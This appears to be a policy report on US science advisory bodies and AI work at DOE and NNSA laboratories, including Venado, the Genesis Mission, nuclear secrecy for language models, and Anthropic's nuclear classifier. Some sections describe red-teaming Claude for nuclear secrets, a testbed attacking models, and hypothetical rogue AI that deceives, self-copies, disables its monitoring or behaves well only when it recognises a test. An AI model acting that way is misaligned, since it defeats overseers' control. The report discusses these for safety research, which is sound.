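Late in 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency for high-risk research, told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because none of them met its standards, which included significant research achievements and a tenured post at a research university. DARPA then cancelled its contract, which was worth $1.5 million, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Other agencies paid JASON through DARPA, so the cancellation threatened the group's whole annual budget of about $3.5 million.

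DARPA's stated reason was that its needs had moved to information technology while JASON remained a group of physicists. Members answered that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in other fields and that they had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. DARPA had a point, since a group that chooses its own members can easily keep choosing similar people. But it could have taken its computing questions elsewhere. Insisting on three particular people looks more like an attempt to influence the group's agenda, as several members believed. Puzzanghera adds that some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's views on missile defence and the possible need for nuclear tests. DARPA's director would not discuss the dispute, so the case for a political motive comes mostly from JASON's side.

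Representative Rush Holt asked congressional leaders to restore JASON's funding in a letter printed in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). The Pentagon office that supervised DARPA then agreed to sponsor JASON and signed a $3.3 million contract on May 10, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON kept its right to choose its members. In 2025, Steven Koonin, the chairman who had defended that right, joined the Climate Working Group, whose members the energy secretary had picked himself.

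### The NNSA takes over, 2019

The second crisis came on March 28, 2019, when the Pentagon cancelled the competition to replace JASON's umbrella contract, days before that contract ran out. It offered to pay for one study but gave other agencies no way to add their own. Officially, the decision had nothing to do with membership. A Pentagon spokeswoman told Gizmodo only that "our requirements have changed". JASON's vice chair warned that the group might effectively disband after its spring meeting.

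The news came out on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing with Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA. She praised JASON's reports, according to Defense News (2019), and her agency wanted its ongoing JASON studies finished. *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (Physics World, 2019) reports that by the end of the month the NNSA had provided funding to last until January 2020. Defense Daily reports that the deal was worth $5 million and covered three studies, including the letter on pits, and that the NNSA later extended it for up to a year. In December, Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON similar to the old ones, according to FAS (2019). JASON was still working for the NNSA through MITRE in 2026.

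The NNSA, whose weapons work JASON regularly checks, thus now held JASON's contract. JASON's letter on pits and its 2026 report show no sign that dependence on the NNSA softened the science. The letter urged the NNSA to make pits about five months after the agency awarded the $5 million, which might raise suspicion, but it also criticised the agency's research on ageing. The 2026 report gave the NNSA a finding that weakened the agency's argument for speed. The agency's influence is easier to see in how long the public waited to read JASON's work.

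### The Office of Science's advisers

Most of the Department of Energy's advisers have never had JASON's control over membership. Until 2025, six specialist committees advised the Office of Science on fields such as computing, fusion, and biological and environmental research. The oldest, for particle physics, dated from 1967. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, reports that the department ended all six in early August, after President Trump told agencies to eliminate unnecessary committees that no law required. On September 30 the department announced a single replacement, the Office of Science Advisory Committee. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, said the new body would deal in a "streamlined and flexible way" with research that crosses disciplines. That aim is reasonable when AI affects every field the office funds, but about 20 people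 now have to cover the work of six committees.

Under the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter*, the under secretary or a deputy appoints the members and chair, and a department employee approves each agenda. The committee expires after two years unless the department renews it. The under secretary can also remove any member, according to the department's *Federal Advisory Committee* page. In February 2026 Gil appointed Persis Drell, a Stanford physicist and former director of one of the department's laboratories, as chair. The 21 members include William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026).

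The members are eminent, and being chosen by an official doesn't make an expert dishonest. The committee's assignments are a bigger limitation, because scientists who have helped to plan a programme are badly placed to argue later that it was a mistake. In March Gil (2026) announced subcommittees on new facilities, quantum science and the Genesis Mission, the department's AI programme. He wanted the last two to help define "the goals and execution strategies" in their areas. In July, Kohli and a university president presented a roadmap for the Genesis Mission to the full committee.

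The department has dropped advisers before. Physics Today's *Bodman Disbands DOE advisory board* (2006) reports that Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman disbanded the board whose task force had produced the Galvin report on the laboratories. His spokesman explained that White House priorities had already largely set the department's course.

| | JASON | Office of Science Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
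| Who chooses members | JASON's leaders | Under secretary for science |
| Who sets the questions | Paying agency, sometimes Congress | Mainly the department |
| What the public can see | What the agency releases | Records, subject to legal exemptions |
| How the work can end | Agencies stop paying | Department ends it or lets the charter lapse |

### A review board for AI safety research

JASON's control over its membership helps keep its answers honest once an agency has asked a question, but it doesn't keep the group funded. In the crises of 2002 and 2019, JASON survived because another government office wanted its work and could pay for it. JASON had plenty of customers both times, but nearly lost them all because they paid through one office. An AI review board would therefore be safer with several funders, but each would need its own contract with the board.

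A secret report can still do some good. JASON's members think they are most useful on classified science, which can't go through ordinary peer review and which small, isolated groups may get badly wrong. Suppose the five imagined researchers at Livermore found that a commercial model gave confident wrong answers about old warhead records. Reviewers with clearances could check those answers against the records, which most university scientists could not do. But if the reviewers reported only to the NNSA, Livermore might fix its own system while hospitals using the same model never learned of the fault.

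The board would therefore need to publish an unclassified summary, and the pit study shows why the agency shouldn't control the release. A fairer rule would let the board publish the summary after a classification check with a deadline. The board should also be able to choose some of its own questions. Otherwise the NNSA could ask how quickly the model searches the warhead records, get an honest answer, and never ask whether the results are correct.

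## AI at the weapons laboratories and the open-science laboratories, 2023 to 2026

An AI safety team looking for a government supercomputer could go to a weapons laboratory (Livermore for El Capitan or Los Alamos for Venado) or an open-science laboratory (Oak Ridge for Frontier or Argonne for Aurora). El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora can each do more than a billion billion calculations a second, which is more than most university teams will need. The choice therefore depends mainly on who may use each machine, for what purpose, and whether they can publish their results.

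### The two kinds of host

| | El Capitan | Venado | Frontier and Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | NNSA | Weapons and science programmes at Los Alamos | Office of Science |
| Who gets time | Mainly the three weapons laboratories | The NNSA's laboratories | Mostly winners of open competitions |
| Foreign researchers | Need a clearance, which few can get | Same, since 2025 | May apply, subject to vetting |
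| Publication | Much of the work is secret | Usual at first, restricted since 2025 | Normal and expected |
| Classified work | The machine's main purpose | None in 2024, main use since 2025 | Little or none |

The NNSA bought El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that one team also used it to predict the shapes of proteins much faster than before, which could help in designing drugs. The five imagined interpretability researchers would be more likely to get time on Tuolumne, a smaller Livermore machine of the same design for unclassified work.

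With rare exceptions, the government gives security clearances only to US citizens, which could decide the matter for many AI teams. If one of the five were Canadian, she could apply to use Frontier but could not log in to Venado.

Openly published research may still have a national-security purpose. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reports that unclassified research at Los Alamos typically appears in scientific journals. But Nick Generous, a scientist there, pointed out that "unclassified doesn't mean that it doesn't have national security relevance."

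### Competing for machine time

The think tank IFP notes that the Department of Energy lets outside scientists use its flagship computers through several programmes. The largest, INCITE, is a yearly competition for up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Researchers at universities, companies and laboratories anywhere in the world can enter without holding a research grant from the department.

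Applicants for computing time explain their scientific question and show that their software runs well on the machine. Outside scientists judge the question and computing specialists the software. Winners pay nothing if they publish their results. A second competition favours subjects closer to the department's mission, and the computing centres' directors give out the remaining time.

The centres award time in node-hours, where a node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up the machine. If the five researchers wanted 200 nodes for 500 hours, they would ask for 100,000 node-hours. Frontier has roughly 9,400 nodes, so the request would equal about eleven hours of the whole machine.

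This process does well on the first two of the report's four tests, because scientists propose their own questions and know in advance how many computing hours they have. But it suits some AI safety research badly. The competition is meant for work that only a very large computer can do, while interpretability often means running thousands of small experiments on a model that fits on a few nodes. Reviewers might reasonably tell such a team to use a smaller machine.

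Outside researchers usually need a staff collaborator at a weapons laboratory, and the collaborator's programme provides the computer time. This can be quicker than a yearly competition for it, but the team then depends on one sponsor.

### Venado

Los Alamos opened the Venado supercomputer on April 15, 2024, for both national security and basic science. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024), an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia predicted breakthroughs in "materials science, renewable energy, astrophysics and more." The laboratory had already tested it on simulations of atoms and stars. Its early plans also included modelling power grids and using unmanned vehicles to help stop wildfires.

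That July, staff told Nextgov/FCW that both the weapons programme and the laboratory's science side had paid for Venado. Jim Lujan, who managed the computing programme, said they would eventually "cleave off a portion of Venado" for classified work. They had not set a date. Los Alamos expected a separate machine for classified AI in October. Its new partnership with OpenAI did not involve Venado.

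The plan changed within six months. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI said up to 15,000 scientists could have access, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research*. OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

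In May, a company representative accompanied by armed guards delivered the first model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, in locked metal briefcases. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. One staff member told Vox that demand was overwhelming and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it."

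By August 2025 Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on the classified network. The NNSA (2025) listed its new uses as studying how plutonium ages, checking safeguards against biological threats and other national-security research. Los Alamos, which is due to make new plutonium cores, is using a commercial AI model to study how long the existing ones will last. Errors in the model could affect a very expensive decision about replacing them. An AI safety team could look for such errors, but on Venado it would need clearances and might not be able to publish what it found.

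Officials have said more than once that moving Venado to classified work was always the plan. Mark Chadwick, who oversees computing at Los Alamos, said so in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), adding that the move had come quickly because AI was advancing so fast. The laboratory had always meant to do some classified work on Venado, but in 2024 his colleagues spoke of moving a portion of the machine at some point in its life. About a year after it opened, the whole machine was moving.

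Venado had both civilian and military purposes from the start, so its move isn't a clear case of research bending toward national security. The laboratory does not seem to have promised civilian scientists a fixed number of years on it. But the move is the most recent example of a weapons laboratory taking a machine away from open science for its security programmes. Even if every official had acted in good faith, the five researchers could have started work on Venado in 2024 and lost access to it a year later.

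In August 2025, Los Alamos expected to install a replacement AI machine for basic science in 2026. In July 2026, the NNSA (2026) presented plans for two new computers there, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open science. Civilian users should therefore have a large AI machine again. A computer built for open science from the start is better protected than a share of a computer used for both purposes.

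The two programmes do not always need the same hardware. Simulating a weapon requires double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits so that rounding errors don't build up over billions of steps. AI models work well with far fewer digits, and chipmakers increasingly design chips for them. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that computing managers at Sandia are worried about finding suitable chips and are testing some from a small Israeli company. Even with this difference, a safety team may have to compete with weapons designers for a machine full of AI chips. On Venado, the weapons scientists soon wanted to use AI too.

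### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy runs it, and all 17 of the department's laboratories take part. In February 2026, the department published a list of 26 challenges for the mission, which Nuclear News describes in *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). IFP sorts the challenges as follows.

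| Group | Number of challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 8 | Predicting the water available for energy |
| Cost and efficiency | 7 | Halving the cost of operating nuclear reactors |
| National security | 6 | Designing and producing new weapons faster |
| Manufacturing | 3 | Making biofuels and biochemicals on a large scale |
| Data centres | 1 | Connecting new data centres to the power grid |
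| Historic data | 1 | Digitising eight decades of nuclear records |

Scoles (2026) argues in *Genesis is sold as AI for science* that the programme's first public challenges point directly to nuclear weapons. The full list only partly supports this. Five of the six national-security challenges concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats, and the sixth concerns critical minerals. Three other challenges, on nuclear experiments, nuclear safety paperwork and old nuclear records, would also help the NNSA. Together with the five nuclear ones, they make up eight of the 26 challenges (31%), which is a large share for a programme that the department presents as a boost to discovery, but still a minority.

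The NNSA's share of the funding is somewhat larger. IFP reports that the 2025 tax and spending law provided $150 million for civilian AI research at the department and $115 million for the NNSA, or 43% of the total.

The first large round of awards was more civilian. In July 2026 the department announced 278 teams that were to share $250 million, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, and Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, names fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals among the subjects. Livermore leads another ten, in fields including biology, Earth science and fundamental physics. The weapons laboratories therefore lead roughly 8% of the projects, and much of that work has no obvious connection to weapons. They will do civilian science when a civilian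 office pays for it, as they did with the genome work in the 1980s.

None of the 26 challenges is about AI safety, but some would require it. For the challenge on nuclear safety paperwork, the department wants "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs" and complete records of what the AI did. A team could study reliable AI as part of this challenge, but it would start from the needs of a nuclear facility. To study why chatbots conceal their mistakes, for example, the team would have to show that the answer would speed up the paperwork.

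The second half of Genesis is a shared computing platform, and how well Genesis supports other research depends partly on it. In the July demonstration, users logged in once, chose an AI model and began work without going through government purchasing. The platform is also meant to give them laboratory data, simulation tools and supercomputer time. IFP argues that building this for all scientists differs from solving 26 particular challenges, and that the department should decide which matters more. An AI safety team would be much better off with the general platform, because if access came only through the challenges, the department would have chosen the team's broad subject before it applied.

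The platform covers both kinds of laboratory. The Department of Energy has one team preparing its data and the NNSA's for "accelerated discovery and national security," and another connecting their computers. The teams cannot put everything in one place because the law still forbids showing Restricted Data to people without clearances. Research is therefore likely to flow in one direction, since the NNSA can apply any useful method from the open side to weapons, but a finding from the classified side has to pass a review before anyone else can use it.

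Genesis also competes with other research for money. According to IFP, most of its funding has come from existing budgets, including the laboratory directors' discretionary research money. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for a $1.2 billion office for AI and quantum computing. A draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for related work. Industry has promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models.

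### The "dark side" of Genesis

A week after the executive order, the NNSA issued a request for information asking companies, universities and think tanks how they could help it use AI in classified work. The NNSA (2025) said its part of Genesis included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as well as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering."

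The announcement does not define "self-improving." The term could describe a fairly ordinary process in which a model predicts how a metal behaves under pressure, a conventional simulation checks the prediction, and the corrected answers go into the next round of training. The main risk is that the model learns a mistake in the simulation, which gets harder to notice with each round. Many AI safety researchers would take the term to mean a system that designs better versions of itself, perhaps faster than people can check them. The NNSA's reference to physics and engineering makes the first meaning more likely. In either case, someone should test each version before using it, but safety was not one of the four main topics in the request.

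Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that while Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, worked on bringing companies into Genesis, his own job was "to run the dark side of that." FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that he was talking about protecting the agency's assets and keeping up with industry. He was probably joking about secrecy, not admitting to anything sinister, but the remark accurately describes how the work is divided. The NNSA had just authorised its first cloud computing system for secret and restricted data, partly to support Genesis.

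Williams also said that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI, because companies spend so much more than it does. For decades the weapons programme was a leading customer for supercomputers and could influence how manufacturers built them. Now it has to adapt products that companies design for other buyers, which gives the NNSA its own reason to find out how commercial models fail.

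The three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, have built a model together. Each has data that it cannot easily give to the others, so they used federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the procedure. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents and sends the others only the resulting weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Software averages the weights, and each laboratory starts the next round from the average.

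The NNSA's weapons simulation programme paid for the project, which has produced a working prototype. The project is plainly intended to serve the weapons mission. An official of that programme said the agency needs to be able to train and retrain models on its classified data. But the researchers still have to stop the model from memorising documents and repeating them, a general problem that hospitals would also face if they trained a model together on patient records. The method could be useful to hospitals if the laboratories published it, and the averaging it uses is not secret.

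### Safety research and testing

The weapons laboratories already do some research that AI safety specialists would recognise as part of their field. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports new work by its Center for Applied Scientific Computing on sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks, two ways to make a large model easier to understand.

A sparse autoencoder works on a model that is already trained. At any moment, the model's internal signals form a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in several unrelated ideas. Researchers train the autoencoder, a second network, to rewrite the list using a few entries from a much larger dictionary and then rebuild the original list from those entries, penalising it for errors and for using too many entries. If this works, one entry might be active mainly when the text is about corrosion, and researchers can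 switch that entry off to see whether the model's answer changes. The rebuilt list is never perfect, though, and whatever it leaves out may be important.

A concept bottleneck changes the model itself so that it must first predict concepts that people have named, then base its answer only on those. A system that inspects metal parts might first estimate whether a part is cracked and whether it is too thin, then decide whether to reject it. An engineer who sees that the "crack" is only a scratch can correct the estimate, and the decision changes. But the system will miss any fault that the named concepts don't cover.

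Both methods could be applied as easily to a medical model as to one used on warheads, but the laboratory's purpose is narrower. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* presents AI as supporting the NNSA's mission, with an emphasis on "trust, validation and responsible use". That mission may be enough to sustain interpretability research at Livermore, because weapons designers need to know when to trust a model, but it gives managers less reason to fund research on risks that only the public faces.

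Computer scientists at Los Alamos described a simpler check to Nextgov/FCW. They train several models on the same data and compare the answers. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Galen Shipman, one of the scientists, said a deep neural network is "not quite as bad as a black box, but it's pretty close." The check misses any mistake that all the models share.

In 2024, Shipman's colleagues were also developing two language models for weapons scientists, one to search the laboratory's weapons documents and the other to help train new staff. The hypothetical warhead-records model in earlier sections is therefore close to a real one. New staff are the least likely to notice a confident wrong answer, so a safety team could be very useful there.

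Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI on safety. In 2024 it wanted to learn how to evaluate the company's models and reduce the risks of using them in biology laboratories. The NNSA later said such projects had "improved AI safety" but gave no supporting results.

Livermore's most practical contribution may be Mjölnir, a system for testing AI models. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, a power company, equipment maker or researcher uploads a model, and the system runs attacks meant to manipulate its output or make it reveal sensitive information. Because different models face the same attacks, a company can compare them before deciding which one to trust with its equipment.

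Mjölnir's sponsor is the Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergencies, which is separate from the NNSA. Mjölnir has a security purpose but is not weapons work, and its users are mostly outside the laboratory. It shows that a weapons laboratory can test AI for civilian benefit if a sponsor wants it. However, it covers only part of AI safety, because a model that resists every attack can still give a grid operator bad advice in normal operation.

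### The Los Alamos paper on powerful AI

In November 2025, two Los Alamos scientists and a guest scientist there wrote the most ambitious proposal from inside a weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that current US defence plans cannot keep the country safe as AI improves. The laboratory's national-security offices paid for the work.

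They first argue that AI makes unreliable the guesses about future enemy technology that the United States uses to design submarines and missiles meant to last until late this century. In weather forecasting, for example, one AI model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, faster computers alone would take between 15 and 16 doublings, or about 23 years, to produce the same gain.

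The paper's second argument is about cost. If six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, that idea costs about $1.4 million in salaries. The paper estimates that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) could produce and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each AI idea would cost 30 cents, so it would be worth trying even if it were several million times less likely to work than the experts' idea.

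The calculation applies only when ideas are easy to check, as the paper acknowledges. It is easy to check whether a method factors a large number, but much harder to check whether a new weapon would work. A thousand ideas from the same model may also share a flaw, which would make them equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. Even so, the argument reasonably explains why a government might want to run very large numbers of AI agents before a rival does.

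Generous and his co-authors describe uncontrolled, or "rogue", AI as a new kind of threat that could deceive people, copy itself to other computers and obtain its own computing power. Deterrence would probably fail against it, because it might not care about punishment. They consider such a system worth preparing for, though it may be unlikely in the near term. The evidence they cite is indirect, mainly tests of separate abilities and AI companies' own safety policies.

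They call for monitoring, including an "air-gapped machine to study rogue AI in realistic environments." They also call for tighter secrecy about methods of detecting malicious AI, and for teams and equipment to be ready in case a malicious system gets out of control.

An air-gapped computer has no connection to outside networks, so a model on it has no ordinary way to copy itself elsewhere. Researchers could build an imitation company network on the computer, give the model a job there, and watch whether it tried to steal passwords or switch off its own monitoring. They could repeat the experiment with different instructions to find out what caused the behaviour. Making the test realistic is hard, and a model might behave well only because it has recognised the imitation. This would clearly be AI safety research, and there is a good case for doing it at a laboratory with long experience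 of isolated computers.

The paper's main proposal for the laboratories, however, is an "AI Factory for Defense Science," a large computing system on which AI agents would look for military breakthroughs and for weaknesses in American defences. Nearly every part of the laboratory would use it. The paper suggests that rivals may already be generating tens of thousands of such breakthroughs a week, or may soon be, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

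The two proposals would need similar computers and many of the same people. If both existed and the budget shrank, the factory's customers, including weapons designers, intelligence analysts and cyber specialists, would have reason to defend it. The isolated machine would have only its researchers to defend it, unless Congress funded it separately. The factory could also create safety problems, since it would run many capable agents on dangerous questions. That might give the safety team more to study, but the laboratory would then both operate the system and employ its critics, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors.

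The paper also recommends a new AI organisation inside the laboratories, "insulated from these pressures yet tightly integrated with mission needs." These pressures are old working habits and slow procedures, whereas an AI safety team would need protection from having its time taken up by mission work. The proposed organisation would serve defence from its first day, so it could not bend toward defence later.

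### What the weapons laboratories can offer

The best argument for these hosts is that some AI safety research needs resources that few other places have. An AI company is unlikely to put its most valuable weights on an ordinary university computer, where a foreign intelligence service might steal them, but OpenAI was willing to send its weights to Los Alamos. Interpretability researchers may need a machine with that level of protection to study the internals of the strongest commercial models. However, OpenAI sent the model for scientists to use, so a team that wanted to study its internals would probably have to negotiate separate permission.

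The laboratories' second advantage is their staff. Researchers testing whether a chatbot could help somebody build a nuclear weapon have to know which of its answers are right. Only people with clearances can fully judge that, and most of them work at or near these laboratories. A university team could measure how often a chatbot refuses to help, but it could not tell a dangerous answer from a convincing but useless one. The NNSA has already worked with the AI company Anthropic on assessing whether chatbots could give this kind of help.

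The laboratories also know how to engineer systems that must not fail. Sandia's engineers made warheads safer by planning which parts would fail first in a fire. AI developers could similarly assume that a model will sometimes misbehave and limit what it can access when it does. The comparison has limits, because engineers can burn a circuit board to see how it fails, while nobody can list in advance all the ways a language model might go wrong. The habit of planning for failure is still useful, and it is less common in companies racing to release products.

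These advantages matter most for the fairly small set of questions that involve dangerous knowledge or weights that a company will not release. Much interpretability research uses models that anyone can download, so a clearance doesn't help, and requiring one may exclude foreign team members. Frontier and Aurora are large enough for this work, and a team that wins time on them can choose its own question and publish the answer.

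## Nuclear secrecy applied to language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model can write about hydrogen bombs because its training text includes encyclopedias, textbooks and old journal articles, much the same sources that Howard Morland used for his article in The Progressive. If a chatbot combined them as well as he did, the government could argue that its answer was Restricted Data as soon as it appeared. People who test or study such a model could then possess Restricted Data without ever having had access to any.

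### What the definition could cover

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on weapons design and makes no exception for computer-generated text. How it applies to AI is still a matter of legal opinion, and depends on whether the material is an answer, a test question, a test score or a finding about a model's internals.

The Atomic Energy Act applies most clearly to a model's answers, since working instructions for part of a weapon are plainly data on weapons design, whoever or whatever wrote them. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton see a high chance of liability under the Act even if the model used only public sources. They report that the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976.

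It is harder to say who would have broken the law, because the Act's penalties depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the Progressive case, having found the article dangerous, more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm. Under that approach, a company that had publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024, would have supplied evidence against itself. That would be unfortunate, since it would punish companies for being candid.

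Chatbots also make things up, and a false weapon design may not be a secret. But if an official classifies one answer and releases another, that shows readers which one to believe. Testers who know the secrets therefore cannot safely say in public which of a model's answers worried them.

A test question can itself be secret if it includes a secret dimension or shows which engineering problem matters most, though asking how a reactor works reveals nothing. An answer key for difficult weapons questions would almost certainly contain Restricted Data.

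A score such as "14 right out of 20" is different because it is a fact about the model, so on an ordinary reading the definition doesn't cover it. The government could still classify the score from its own test under the ordinary classification system, for example because a foreign weapons programme could use it to choose a chatbot. Results for each question are riskier, since anyone who also had the model's answers could combine the two into an answer key.

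A finding about a model's internals would rarely be Restricted Data. Someone who learns that certain signals become active whenever a model writes about reactors learns nothing about how to build one. Zhang and Henderson raise the harder question of whether publicly downloadable weights might be born secret if people can extract nuclear information from them. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

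This distinction is practical, but it is hard to find in the statute. Data that is born secret stays secret even if a filter makes disclosure less likely. If the theory applies to public weights, it seems to apply to private ones as well, and a company's engineers would then be handling Restricted Data every day without clearances. A court might well reject the theory for that reason.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance, because informal talks with officials may work for a few large companies but not for small ones. They also think the Act might override state laws on nuclear information in AI, which would leave the matter to federal agencies. Other federal rules may also apply to a model's answers. Just Security notes that current models can probably generate technical information covered by arms export controls.

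AI research is not secret merely because it is about AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no agency can classify AI research in general unless Congress clearly grants it that authority. Even then, courts would presume that an order against publication was unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Their conclusion is more persuasive because they are sympathetic to such secrecy and regard the Atomic Energy Act as a good precedent for it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also cites the Act as a precedent, and considers requiring some AI researchers to work in the kind of secure rooms used for classified material.

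### The NNSA and Claude

In April 2024 the NNSA began testing Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first such use of a leading AI model. The agency's specialists "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. The top secret environment let them compare the model's answers with real secrets and kept any dangerous answers on a system built to hold them.

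The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and later included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive, so the public does not know whether testers ever got anything useful from Claude. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

Later tests may be easier to arrange because the NNSA (2026) set up its new cloud system for secret data with Amazon Web Services, which Anthropic had used in 2024 to prepare Claude for government use.

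### Building a classifier without sharing secrets

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as a tool for distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

Developers normally build a classifier from real examples, but the NNSA could not hand over nuclear secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the NNSA tested Claude for a year and then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, keeping the list at a level of secrecy that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them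 through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

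These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of worrying prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be 219 worrying prompts and 81 harmless ones.

A perfect record on 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but 81 prompts are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on 81 of them about one time in 20. Even a much lower rate could be a problem for a chatbot with a huge number of users.

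If one conversation in a million is dangerous, 100 million conversations would include 100 dangerous ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

| Share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3.6 million | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
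| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | About half |

The top row is too pessimistic, because most people ask chatbots about subjects like recipes and homework, which a nuclear classifier should rarely confuse with bomb-making. Suppose only one conversation in a thousand touches on a nuclear subject and only these can cause false alarms. Even at the 3.6% rate, there would be 3,600 false alarms, and one flag in 39 would be genuine. A small team could probably review that many flags, especially if software checked them first.

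Anthropic uses such a check. When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is good evidence that the classifier works outside the artificial test, but weaker evidence that it would catch people trying to avoid detection.

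Establishing a false-alarm rate below one in a million would take about three million harmless conversations without a false alarm, far more than a few hundred prompts. Anthropic could estimate the rate from its live traffic, but it published no count of false alarms or of genuine cases. It said only that the classifier monitors "a percentage" of Claude's traffic. If that were 1%, the classifier would check about one of the 100 dangerous conversations.

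Anthropic had good reason to withhold the NNSA's list, because publishing it would help people avoid detection. If the share of traffic it monitors is low, disclosing that might also encourage misuse. But a count of false alarms would reveal little, and it would help other companies decide whether to adopt the system.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater." She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right that a model cannot repeat a secret document it never had access to, but Morland pieced together a secret without seeing such a document, and Claude might be able to do the same. The NNSA's test results might settle whether it can, but only the agency and Anthropic have them.

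The partnership was security work from the beginning, so it did not bend toward national security. Its weakness is that it depends on good relations between one company and the government. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that on February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had wanted to exclude two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and had been in dispute with the Pentagon over them.

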